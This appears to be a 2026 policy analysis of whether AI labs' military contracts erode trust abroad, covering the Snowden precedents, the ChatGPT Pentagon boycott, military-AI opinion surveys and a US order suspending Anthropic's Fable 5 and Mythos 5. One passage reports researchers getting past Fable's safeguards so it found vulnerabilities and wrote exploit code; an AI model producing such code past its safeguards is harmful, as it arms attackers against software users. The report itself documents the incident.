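Risky searches fell by 3.3 points in the United States and by 1.9 points elsewhere. Section 702 targets foreigners and protects them less, so they should have reacted more than Americans if people were mainly responding to their legal position. Perhaps Americans heard more about the story, or felt more exposed to their own government. But people outside the United States, unlike Americans, also searched less for things that might get them into trouble with a friend.

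Few people left Google. At the end of 2013, traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises privacy, was 0.4% of Google's, even after growing quickly that year. The study's data end in December 2013, so they don't show how long people stayed cautious.

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney studied Wikipedia articles on subjects that might make readers worry about their privacy, such as terrorism. Monthly views of these articles had risen to about 3.0 million just before the leaks and fell to 2.2 million within two months. Fourteen months later they were still below 2.5 million, according to a Reuters account in Common Dreams (2016). Wikipedia was not one of the nine PRISM companies, so readers were probably avoiding the subjects more than Wikipedia itself.

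Chatbot users could react the same way. Someone might keep paying for ChatGPT but stop asking it about a protest or an illness. The lab's subscriber numbers would not show this loss of trust.

### Contracts lost in Germany and Brazil

Governments could act on their distrust more easily than individuals, especially when they were about to sign or renew a contract. In June 2014, Germany's interior ministry announced it would drop Verizon, the American telecoms company that had provided a network linking ministries in Berlin and Bonn since 2010. The ministry's statement mentioned "the ties revealed between foreign intelligence agencies and firms", according to Fox Business' *German Gov't Cancels Verizon Contract in Wake of U.S. Spying Row*.

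Berlin itself gave surveillance as a reason for ending its contract with Verizon, which is stronger evidence than a fall in sales that happens to follow a scandal. A ministry spokesman called Verizon's legal duties to the NSA "one of the reasons", as Capacity Media's *German government cancels Verizon contract* reported, and the ministry also mentioned the growing danger from viruses. Germany was already reviewing the contract when news broke that the NSA had targeted Chancellor Angela Merkel, according to CRN's *German Government Ends Contract With Verizon Over U.S. Spying Concerns*. Accounts differ on whether Berlin cancelled the contract early or let it run out in 2015, and nobody published its value. Deutsche Telekom, which already handled the government's most sensitive communications, took over the work.

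Boeing's loss in Brazil was much larger, but its cause is less certain. In May 2013, an aide to President Dilma Rousseff told Reuters that Rousseff was ready to sign a fighter jet deal with Boeing. Snowden's documents then showed that the NSA had spied on her communications and on Petrobras, the state oil company. In December, Brazil chose Sweden's Saab to supply 36 jets for $4.5 billion. A Reuters report in the Deccan Herald cited unnamed Brazilian officials who said the spying was the deciding factor.

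The defense minister publicly gave different reasons: price, maintenance costs and Saab's willingness to share technology. IBTimes UK's *Brazil Chose Saab Jet Fighter over Boeing 'because of Snowden Scandal'* notes that some commentators thought Brazil had decided before the scandal. The officials' account is plausible, since a government has diplomatic reasons not to say it made a $4.5 billion purchase out of anger. But nobody had accused Boeing of spying on Brazil. If the officials are right, Rousseff rejected Boeing to punish Washington. An AI lab could lose a contract in the same way without having done any defense work.

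### Two data agreements struck down

Snowden's disclosures had their most lasting effect in court. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data regulator that Facebook was sending Europeans' data to a country whose intelligence agencies could read it. In October 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Safe Harbor, the agreement that had let thousands of American companies receive such data if they promised to follow certain privacy principles. The court held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy.

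The same court struck down its replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2020. The court found that Section 702 surveillance was not limited to what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it in an independent court.

Data kept crossing the Atlantic after both rulings, mostly under standard contract clauses, which the court allowed if companies checked whether the data would be safe. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2 billion for transfers under these clauses. A third agreement took effect that July. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it by the French politician Philippe Latombe, who appealed.

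These costs came from privacy law, not from defense work or users' distrust. But they show that evidence of spying can create legal obstacles that last long after the public has stopped worrying about it.

European officials have also considered excluding foreign providers from some work. The European Commission asked for a clause reserving the highest level of a planned cloud certificate for providers with European headquarters and majority European ownership, according to the EU's security research institute (EUISS, 2025).

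### Huawei and Kaspersky

China came closest to banning American suppliers after the Snowden leaks. Cisco had 60 products on the central government's approved purchasing list in 2012 and none in 2014. Castro and McQuinn report that some people saw this as a response to the leaks, but also describe a wider trade dispute in which the US government had already shut out Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment.

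Governments that distrusted Huawei limited its business. Australia excluded it from 5G mobile networks in 2018. In 2019 the United States restricted American companies from selling it parts and software, so its new phones lost access to Google's apps. In July 2020 Britain told mobile operators to remove all of its 5G equipment by the end of 2027, although ministers expected this to cost up to £2 billion and delay the network by two to three years.

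Governments did all this without publishing proof that Huawei had spied for Beijing through its equipment. They feared what Chinese law might force the company to do. British inspectors who had examined Huawei's code for years found serious security flaws, but the country's cybersecurity agency did not think Chinese state interference had caused them. Britain's immediate reason for changing its policy was that new American sanctions would cut Huawei off from trusted chip suppliers.

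Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone brand. By 2024 revenue had nearly returned to its 2020 peak, with about 70% coming from China. Huawei recovered because it had a large home market, but the foreign networks that had excluded it remained closed to it.

Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, lost the American market in two stages. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove its products, citing the company's ties to Russian officials and laws that could compel it to help Russian intelligence. Weeks later, newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used the software to find NSA files on a contractor's home computer. Kaspersky denied helping them and moved the processing of many customers' data to Switzerland. In June 2024 the Commerce Department nevertheless banned the company from selling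 to any American customer, and Kaspersky closed its US business.

But not all other countries followed, and Kaspersky kept selling where no government stopped it, even though it faced the same accusations everywhere. By its own account, the company's worldwide revenue rose from $698 million in 2017 to $822 million in 2024.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The recent case most like the labs' defense work involves Microsoft and the Israeli military. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Unlike PRISM, this was a commercial relationship that Microsoft had chosen. In May the company had said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

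Microsoft then opened a second review. In September it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. It relied on its own business records and did not read the customer's files. Its president, Brad Smith, said Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country. That promise is broader than Anthropic's red line or OpenAI's Pentagon clause, which protect only Americans.

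Microsoft's withdrawal was only partial, as it kept other contracts with Israel, including cybersecurity work. Sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move its data to Amazon.

There is little sign that customers left Microsoft. Revenue from Azure and related services was 40% higher in July to September 2025 than a year earlier. Worldwide growth could hide losses in particular countries, but the visible pressure came from journalists, employees, campaigners and some investors. Microsoft gave up part of a military relationship without an obvious loss of business. A company may do this to prevent a loss of trust, which makes such losses harder to observe.

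### Why some losses last

| Case | Good substitute | Government ban | Evidence of harm | Cost of switching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud companies in Europe | Few | No | Leaked NSA documents | High | Small loss, then rapid growth |
| Verizon in Germany | Deutsche Telekom | No, but the state was the customer | Leaked NSA documents | Moderate | Lost the contract |
| Boeing in Brazil | Saab | No, but the state was the customer | Leaks about the NSA, not Boeing | Low before signing | Lost the contract |
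| Huawei in allied 5G networks | Ericsson and Nokia | Yes | No public proof of spying | High | Lasting exclusion |
| Kaspersky in the US | Many | Yes | Disputed press reports | Low | Lasting exclusion |
| Microsoft after the Unit 8200 report | Amazon and Google | No | Press reports, partly confirmed | High | No visible loss |

Six well-known cases cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that proof of harm matters less than one might expect. The evidence against the PRISM companies was much stronger than the public evidence against Huawei, yet Huawei lost far more. Huawei faced governments willing to ban it and competitors able to replace it. No mobile operator wants to pay heavily to replace its equipment while its rivals keep theirs, but a ban makes them all bear the cost.

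AI labs in 2026 face little of this government pressure in allied countries. European restrictions such as the French hosting rules mostly concern sensitive public data, so the labs could lose government business without losing many ordinary users.

There is also no proof that defense work has harmed the labs' own customers. A leak showing that a lab had passed its users' chats to a military customer would be more damaging than another contract. Even then, the response to the 2013 Snowden leaks suggests that many users would stay and become more careful.

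Substitutes are easier to find than they were for cloud customers in 2013, at least for someone who objects to one particular lab. A person who leaves ChatGPT can switch to Claude or Gemini the same day, although their makers have done defense work too. Someone who wants to avoid American labs altogether has to choose a company such as France's Mistral, or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Chinese companies face some of the suspicions that ruined Huawei's business in the networks of American allies. But many of their models are free to download, and a business can run one on its own computers without sending its data to China.

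Customers can leave an AI lab more easily than they could leave a cloud company. Even the Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude within months, though it had an order from the top. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) cites observers who say that European governments and businesses rarely manage to move a cloud service even from one American supplier to another. A German manufacturer that buys its AI through Microsoft's cloud might therefore replace OpenAI's model within weeks and still depend on Microsoft.

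## Have users outside the United States left, or lost trust?

American users reacted within a day when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. On Saturday, February 28, 2026, almost four times as many people in the United States uninstalled ChatGPT as the day before. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives this figure for Sensor Tower, which estimates app use. Reactions in other countries are much harder to measure because nearly all the published figures are for the United States.

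### What American users did

One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store rose by 775% on the Saturday and then doubled on the Sunday. Claude, whose maker had just refused the Pentagon's terms, rose to first among the store's US apps, from 124th a month earlier. Monday, March 2, was the first day that more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT.

Some of the other declines are smaller than they look. ChatGPT's US downloads rose by 14% on Friday, then fell by 13% on Saturday, which returned them to roughly Thursday's level. They fell by another 5% on Sunday. The number of Americans using the app also fell by 13% on Saturday, but some of that drop was probably due to the weekend, since many people use chatbots for work. Daily users were down by 2% compared with the previous week.

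### What the 295% figure means

Uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday to Saturday. If 1,000 people uninstalled it on Friday, about 3,950 did on Saturday. The figure doesn't measure the share of users who left.

Lee adds that ChatGPT "has only averaged a 9% DoD uninstall rate" over the previous 30 days. DoD stands for "day-over-day", not the Department of Defense, so the 9% is a change in uninstalls from one day to the next. Some news sites took it for a normal level of uninstalls. Cyber Daily's *ChatGPT uninstalls skyrocket 295% following DOD deal* (2026) put the usual rate at 9% and the new one at 295%, while Politis' *ChatGPT Uninstalls in US Surge 295% After DoD Partnership Announcement* mentioned "daily uninstall rates of around 9 per cent". A reader could easily conclude that 9% of users delete the app on an ordinary day, which would remove 94% of them within a month.

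The 9% is almost certainly the average daily change in the number of uninstalls, calculated the same way as the 295%. That doesn't mean uninstalls were growing by 9% a day. If they double one day and halve the next, they end up where they started, but the average of +100% and −50% is +25%.

We can't work out how many users left because Sensor Tower did not publish the share who uninstall the app on a normal day. If, for example, that share were 0.2% and Friday were a normal day, 2,000 of every million American users would have deleted the app on Friday and 7,900 (about 0.8%) on Saturday.

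Lee also reports that uninstalls from February 28 to March 3 averaged three times the level of the previous 30 days. On the same assumption, 24,000 users per million would have deleted the app over those four days instead of the usual 8,000, an extra loss of 1.6% of users. The table shows how this figure changes with the assumed rate.

| Assumed share who uninstall on a normal day | Share who uninstalled on February 28 | Extra loss over four days |
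|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.0% |

The 2% fall in daily users fits the lower rows better, though new users may have replaced some of those who left. App deletions are also an inexact measure of how many people left, because some people who deleted the app will have kept using the website or reinstalled the app later, and others may have cancelled a subscription but kept the app.

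### Did the boycott last?

ChatGPT returned to first place in the US App Store in March, and 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store after DoD deal* called the backlash "short-lived". But uninstalls were up 413% year over year in March and still up 132% in April, according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026), which cites Sensor Tower. ChatGPT had many more users than a year before, so uninstalls would have risen anyway. But its audience can't have changed much between March and April, so the drop probably means the boycott was fading.

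ChatGPT was also losing market share well before the Pentagon agreement. Its share of daily US users among the seven biggest chatbot apps fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of monthly briefs from another app-data company. Gemini gained most of the share ChatGPT lost. OpenAI had missed its internal target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, two months before it signed the agreement.

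The trend in ChatGPT's share of daily US users changed little after the agreement at the end of February. The share was 45.3% in January, 42% in February, 38.7% in March and 38.1% in April. It fell 3.3 percentage points in the month before the agreement and 3.3 in the month after it.

Claude's share of daily US users rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March and 13.1% in April. In early March, Apptopia attributed Claude's success mostly to a better product and advertising, because the app had been climbing since late January. It had entered the App Store's top ten on February 13, after Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign. But these factors don't explain very well why Claude's share more than doubled in March. The dispute with the Pentagon had put Claude in the news for weeks, and that publicity is probably a large part of the reason.

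People who switched to Claude in protest chose a company that had worked for the Pentagon since 2024 and wanted to continue. Gemini's US downloads also rose a little, although Google had a Pentagon contract too. If these users were reacting to defense work, they seem to have cared more about its limits, or about which company had stood up to the Trump administration, than about whether a lab did it at all.

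### How many people joined QuitGPT?

QuitGPT, the campaign behind the boycott, started in early February, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. That was several weeks before the Pentagon agreement. Activists first objected to the $12.5 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given to a political fundraising group that supports Trump. They also objected that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement was using ChatGPT's technology to screen résumés. At that point about 17,000 people had signed up, according to Analytics Insight's *AI Outrage Sparks QuitGPT Movement as Users Ditch ChatGPT Paid Plans*.

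The agreement made the campaign much bigger. Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, reported on March 2 that the campaign claimed more than 1.5 million participants, and within days the claim had risen to 2.5 million. Some of the new participants shared the earlier complaint about Brockman's donation. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) found people on social media citing it as part of their reason for leaving.

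QuitGPT's website said that 2.5 million people "have taken action", which it described as an estimate from signatures, social media shares and app usage data, according to TechRounder. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that the number includes people who only posted about the boycott, so QuitGPT's totals don't measure how many people stopped using ChatGPT. Because the estimate draws on app data, it doesn't independently confirm what Sensor Tower found.

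Even if all 2.5 million had left for good, they would have been about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. According to *Raving Against the Machine*, a later piece in the newsletter psstpsst, more than four million people had cancelled their subscriptions. That would be 8% of the 50 million subscribers OpenAI had in February, which is hard to believe given how the campaign arrived at its earlier totals.

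The campaign said it was organizing "Americans and people worldwide", according to *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* in Bangladesh's The Business Standard. But none of these reports gives the number of participants who lived outside the United States.

### The few figures from other countries

Germans also downloaded Claude in large numbers. It reached first place in Germany's App Store on March 2, although ChatGPT stayed first in the German Google Play store, according to Knop's *After dispute with Pentagon* on the technology site heise online. The AI Report's *Anthropic's Claude Chatbot Climbs to No. 1 on Apple's U.S. App Store* lists Claude as first in Canada, third in France, fourth in Britain, eighth in Italy and 22nd in Japan on March 1. The AI Report only summarizes other outlets' news, so these ranks may be less reliable.

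App store rankings are poor evidence of distrust. They compare downloads, so a German who tries Claude out of curiosity counts as much as one who switches from ChatGPT in protest. The ranks for March 1 also don't show how far Claude had risen in each country. It may already have been popular in Canada, for example.

Lee reports that ChatGPT's downloads fell by 4% worldwide on Sunday, March 1, compared with 5% in the United States. Downloads must have fallen in other countries too, unless Americans made up at least 80% of the total, which is very unlikely. But a 4% change from a Saturday to a Sunday could be normal. Lee also reports that the number of people using ChatGPT worldwide rose by 3% on the Monday.

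Searches turned up no figures for how many people uninstalled ChatGPT in Germany, Britain, France, India, Japan or Brazil. Sensor Tower presumably has the data, which would help test whether people abroad reacted more strongly than Americans.

Market share data can't replace this test. Apptopia puts ChatGPT's worldwide share of daily users at 73% in August 2025 and 57% in February 2026, but that decline came before the agreement, and Gemini's share rose from 9% to 25% over the same period. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* reports Sensor Tower's estimates that Gemini had 27.7% of the market by May and Claude had 10.3%. Sensor Tower also estimates that Claude had 245 million monthly users, so its growth was not limited to a protest in the United States. But the estimates don't show where those users came from or why they chose Claude.

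### Why growth can hide a loss of trust

The two largest chatbots kept growing. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reported a total of 1.2 billion weekly users, which may include people who use only the company's other products. Gemini had about 750 million monthly users early in the year and passed 1 billion in October, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026). In April, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all among the ten most downloaded apps in the world, according to Ariel's *AI Took Three of the Top Ten App Download Spots in April*.

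The United States has about 340 million people, so at least 860 million of OpenAI's 1.2 billion users must live elsewhere. These totals rule out a mass departure of foreign users, but not a smaller one. OpenAI might have grown faster without the Pentagon agreement. It could also have lost two million users in Germany without a visible effect on the total, because that is less than 1% of the 300 million users it gained between February and September.

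User totals also miss people who stay but become more careful, as Google's users did after the Snowden leaks. Most people who use chatbots seem to use more than one. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 users and found that only 17.6% relied on a single chatbot. Two-thirds used ChatGPT, nearly half used Gemini, and about a quarter each used Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek. The survey is too small to support strong conclusions about any one product. But someone who already uses three chatbots can easily move sensitive work from one to another, and all three companies will still count them as a user.

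### What people abroad think of military AI

Opinion surveys can detect distrust that user totals miss. The most detailed recent survey of attitudes to military AI comes from Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*. They registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance. The polling company Ipsos then questioned 9,000 internet users, 1,000 in each of nine countries, about six ways in which armed forces might use AI:

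- analyzing satellite images to find enemy supply routes
- recommending safe evacuation routes during combat
- controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications
- identifying potential targets for future air strikes
- suggesting options for attack during combat
- detecting and destroying enemy units automatically, without human intervention

Respondents rated each use from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). They also rated how far they trusted the United States, China and Russia to behave responsibly in the world, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The midpoint of both scales is 4. The table shows the average ratings.

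| Country | All six uses | Identifying air strike targets | Destroying units without human intervention | Trust in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.39 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 3.22 |
| Taiwan | 5.30 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 4.02 |
| Spain | 5.15 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 3.07 |
| Italy | 5.00 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 3.01 |
| France | 4.97 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 2.76 |
| United States | 4.88 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 4.64 |
| Germany | 4.83 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 2.61 |
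| Finland | 4.79 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 2.92 |
| Britain | 4.61 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 2.92 |

People in all nine countries found military AI more appropriate than not. The fully autonomous weapon was the least popular use everywhere, and Britain's rating of it was the only average below the midpoint. On average, people in every country found it acceptable to use AI to identify targets for air strikes, which press reports say Claude did in Iran. The French, Italians and Spaniards were slightly more supportive of military AI than Americans.

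Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. Jungherr and colleagues warn that people in different countries may not use the scale in the same way, so a gap between, say, Germany and Finland is weak evidence of a real difference in support.

Real support is probably a little lower than the table suggests, because the averages leave out people who said they could not assess any of the six uses. This group made up 28.5% of respondents in France and 6.6% in China, and people who opposed autonomous weapons on principle were more likely to be in it.

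### Who supports it

The strongest predictor of support for military AI was a favorable view of AI in general. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of AI's benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support, after adjusting for other attitudes, age, gender and education. Hawkish views were the second strongest predictor, at 0.17 points. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that people mostly judge military AI as another kind of AI, using what they know from ordinary life.

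People who saw AI as riskier were slightly more supportive, by 0.10 of a point, which the researchers had not expected. The researchers suggest that some respondents want their own country to have a dangerous technology because its rivals will have it. Moral opposition to machines that kill on their own was almost unrelated to support for the six uses overall, but people who held that view were less willing to accept the fully autonomous weapon.

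Trust in the United States had little to do with support for military AI. In Britain, each extra point of trust was associated with 0.04 of a point more support, so a Briton who trusted the United States completely would be only about a quarter of a point more supportive than one who did not trust it at all. The researchers found no clear relationship in the other seven countries outside the United States. They had not planned this part of the analysis in advance.

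These results suggest that one of the five concerns described earlier, that the work itself is wrong, is less common abroad than the ChatGPT boycott might imply. Many people object to military AI, but they are not a majority in these countries, and the objection seems no more common in France or Spain than in the United States.

Jungherr and colleagues asked about "the military" without saying whose. Finnish respondents may well have pictured their own army defending the border with Russia. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more also supported military AI more, which fits that interpretation. The same people might have answered differently about an American company that picks targets for American forces. The survey experiment proposed earlier would test this by varying whose military the lab works for.

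The survey's timing also makes it hard to use as a baseline. The paper dates it to January 2026, but Ipsos collected answers from January 28 to March 2. That period overlapped with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the first days of the boycott. Some respondents will have heard about both, and the published results don't separate the early answers from the late ones.

### Distrust of the United States

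Low trust in the United States itself, shown in the last column of the table, is a bigger problem for American labs. It was well below the midpoint in all six European countries. Germans trusted the United States about as little as they trusted China, which they rated at 2.59. Spaniards trusted China more than the United States (3.59 compared with 3.07), and Italians trusted it slightly more.

For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, including 28,333 adults outside the United States, how much they trusted the United States to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 37% had some or a lot of trust and 48% had little or none. More people trusted the European Union (53%, with 34% who did not), and fewer trusted China (27%, with 60% who did not).

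Trust varied widely around the median. At least six in ten people in India, Israel, Kenya and Nigeria trusted the United States on AI, as did at least half in Indonesia, South Africa and South Korea. Most Europeans did not. India has more people than the European Union and the United States combined, so an American lab could lose a lot of goodwill in Europe and still grow quickly.

Pew published these results in October 2025, several months before OpenAI signed its classified agreement, so the low trust in Europe cannot be a reaction to that agreement. People's answers depended heavily on their opinion of the United States. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favorable opinion of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavorable one. Trust also differed by political leaning in Australia, where 53% of people on the right trusted the United States to regulate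 AI, compared with 15% of those on the left.

Pew also asked about trust in a government to regulate AI, which is different from trust in a company that makes it. A German could think that Washington will regulate AI badly and still trust Google with her email. Or she might distrust Google because she thinks nobody in Washington will control it. The survey doesn't distinguish between these views.

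European opinion of the United States worsened in 2026. In a May poll reported by the German broadcaster DW, only about one in ten Europeans saw it as an ally. Another survey that year found that trust in the United States had eroded and that its standing as Europe's main partner had fallen, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Europeans call for greater independence*. Some of this distrust extends to technology. The headline of Tech Policy Press' *Almost Two Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds* refers to American technology as a whole, including companies whose products are unrelated to the Pentagon.

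These Europeans have not turned against armed forces in general. In the Bertelsmann survey, 63% saw NATO as a cornerstone of their security. People in the poll DW reported supported defense spending somewhat more than a year earlier, and wanted to rely less on American weapons and more on European ones. Together with the broad support for military AI in the nine-country survey, this suggests that Europeans who dislike a lab's Pentagon contract may mind the American customer more than the military purpose. To confirm that, a pollster would have to name a lab and its customer, which neither Pew nor Jungherr and colleagues did.

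## Have foreign governments stopped relying on US labs?

Many foreign governments complained in 2026 about depending on American AI, and several asked for more of it in the same week. Their purchases are better evidence of trust than their speeches, although a government may buy from a company it distrusts because nothing else works as well. Some governments have moved away from American suppliers, but they mostly cite control as the reason, and few of their decisions look like a reaction to the labs' defense work.

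### The argument that the Pentagon damaged confidence

The London think tank Chatham House published *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) within a week of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threats against Anthropic. The paper points out that suppliers often limit how customers may use a technology, and that a buyer who dislikes the limits can go elsewhere. Hegseth's threat to military contractors went much further, because it could have cut Anthropic off from its cloud storage and chips. Chatham House called the episode "a hammer blow to the trustworthiness of US technology". An American delegation had just been at an AI summit in Delhi, promoting the "American AI Stack" to countries that already felt too dependent on the United States.

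Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes a similar case in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. She argues that if the government broke the limits in OpenAI's contract, OpenAI's only remedy would be to end the contract. Anthropic had assumed it was free to walk away too, but the government punished it. Duffy concludes that any limit a lab negotiates holds only as long as the government is willing to respect it. She thinks American companies have enjoyed a "trust premium" abroad because the law kept them independent of the state, and that Washington is wasting it.

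Both think tanks attribute the harm to the government's coercion of a lab that refused a demand. Neither argues that foreigners distrust labs for serving the military. If they are right, OpenAI loses credibility too, because the government could coerce it in the same way after the next disagreement.

Both pieces are predictions and contain no evidence about foreign buyers. They also appeared before March 26, when Judge Rita Lin first blocked the broadest measures against Anthropic. Foreign customers might find it reassuring that a court acted within a month, though an appeals court later upheld one of the designations.

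Defense work did contribute indirectly. Anthropic had a contract to argue about because it had sought military customers, and Hegseth would have had less leverage over a lab without any. The pressure grew on June 5, when a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit the government's use of their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A lab that wants government work may now have to give up limits that a foreign customer would have valued. But a week later, Washington showed that it could cut off foreign customers without using a defense contract.

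### The order against Fable and Mythos

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber defense program, could use it.

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of their report.

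On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees. The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

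The order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Earlier controls had mainly covered chips and other hardware. The order made no exception for allies, so it applied equally to a British hospital and a Chinese laboratory.

Anthropic obeyed but disputed the reason. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in those results, but if they are correct, Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from a Chinese model.

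The government reversed the order in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign organizations waited longer for Mythos. Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos* reported in July that only certain American organizations had it back.

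As part of its commitments to the US government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised officials earlier access to its most powerful models, a significant amount of computing power, and dedicated teams to work on "shared government priorities". By the time foreign governments regained access to Fable, Anthropic had closer ties to the US government than before.

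### Was the order revenge for the Pentagon dispute?

If the government was punishing Anthropic for its red lines, some of the damage abroad would be due to defense work after all. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers did see the order as punishment. Dean Ball, who had briefly advised the Trump administration on AI, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed the company for describing its own product as a weapon.

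The continued sale of GPT-5.5 is some evidence for revenge, since Anthropic said that model could also do what had alarmed the government. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) suggests another possible motive, that officials wanted to stop Fable's release for everyone and used export controls because that was the tool they had. Consistent with this, Bove, citing Politico, reports that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted.

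Two weeks later, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request, even though it had accepted the Pentagon's terms in February. That makes a general policy on powerful models a more likely explanation for the order than a grudge, though both could have contributed. Either way, choosing the lab that got on better with the Pentagon would not have guaranteed a foreign buyer access. Nor would choosing a lab that had never worked for the Pentagon, because export controls apply to all American companies. Most of the distrust that the order caused therefore can't be attributed to defense work.

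### What allied governments said and asked for

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was among the first leaders to respond. Two days after the order, he said, "It is never a good idea to have one option," according to Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*. He added that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be a mistake to learn nothing from it. He connected the order to his effort to make Canada less dependent on American trade. The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reported that Carney, a former central banker, also compared reliance on a few AI models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 crisis.

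The European Commission said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, called for European control over AI. Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

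French President Emmanuel Macron made the most explicit threat, warning at the G7 summit in Evian on June 17 that "we" would not buy these companies' models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch", according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). The same day, he led talks with other leaders and technology executives about getting the most advanced models to "trusted partners". A diplomat told Bloomberg that Macron planned to push for European access, according to *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

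Other governments also wanted the models back. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to Trump told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one. The EU negotiated with the White House instead of Anthropic because only the White House could restore access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks, days before the order.

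Canada's cyber defense agency had access to Anthropic's most advanced model before the shutdown, and its AI minister had called that access essential to protecting Canadian institutions. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) argued that Canada should demand legal assurances that its firms would not be excluded because of their nationality. Failing that, he wanted Canada to get frontier models before other allies do.

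All these governments were asking for Mythos from a company whose engineers reportedly work at the NSA. They either did not mind or thought they needed it too much to object. Mythos finds software weaknesses better than almost any human expert, so a country without it may be slower to repair its own systems. The requests are evidence that these governments depend on the company, but only weak evidence that they trust it.

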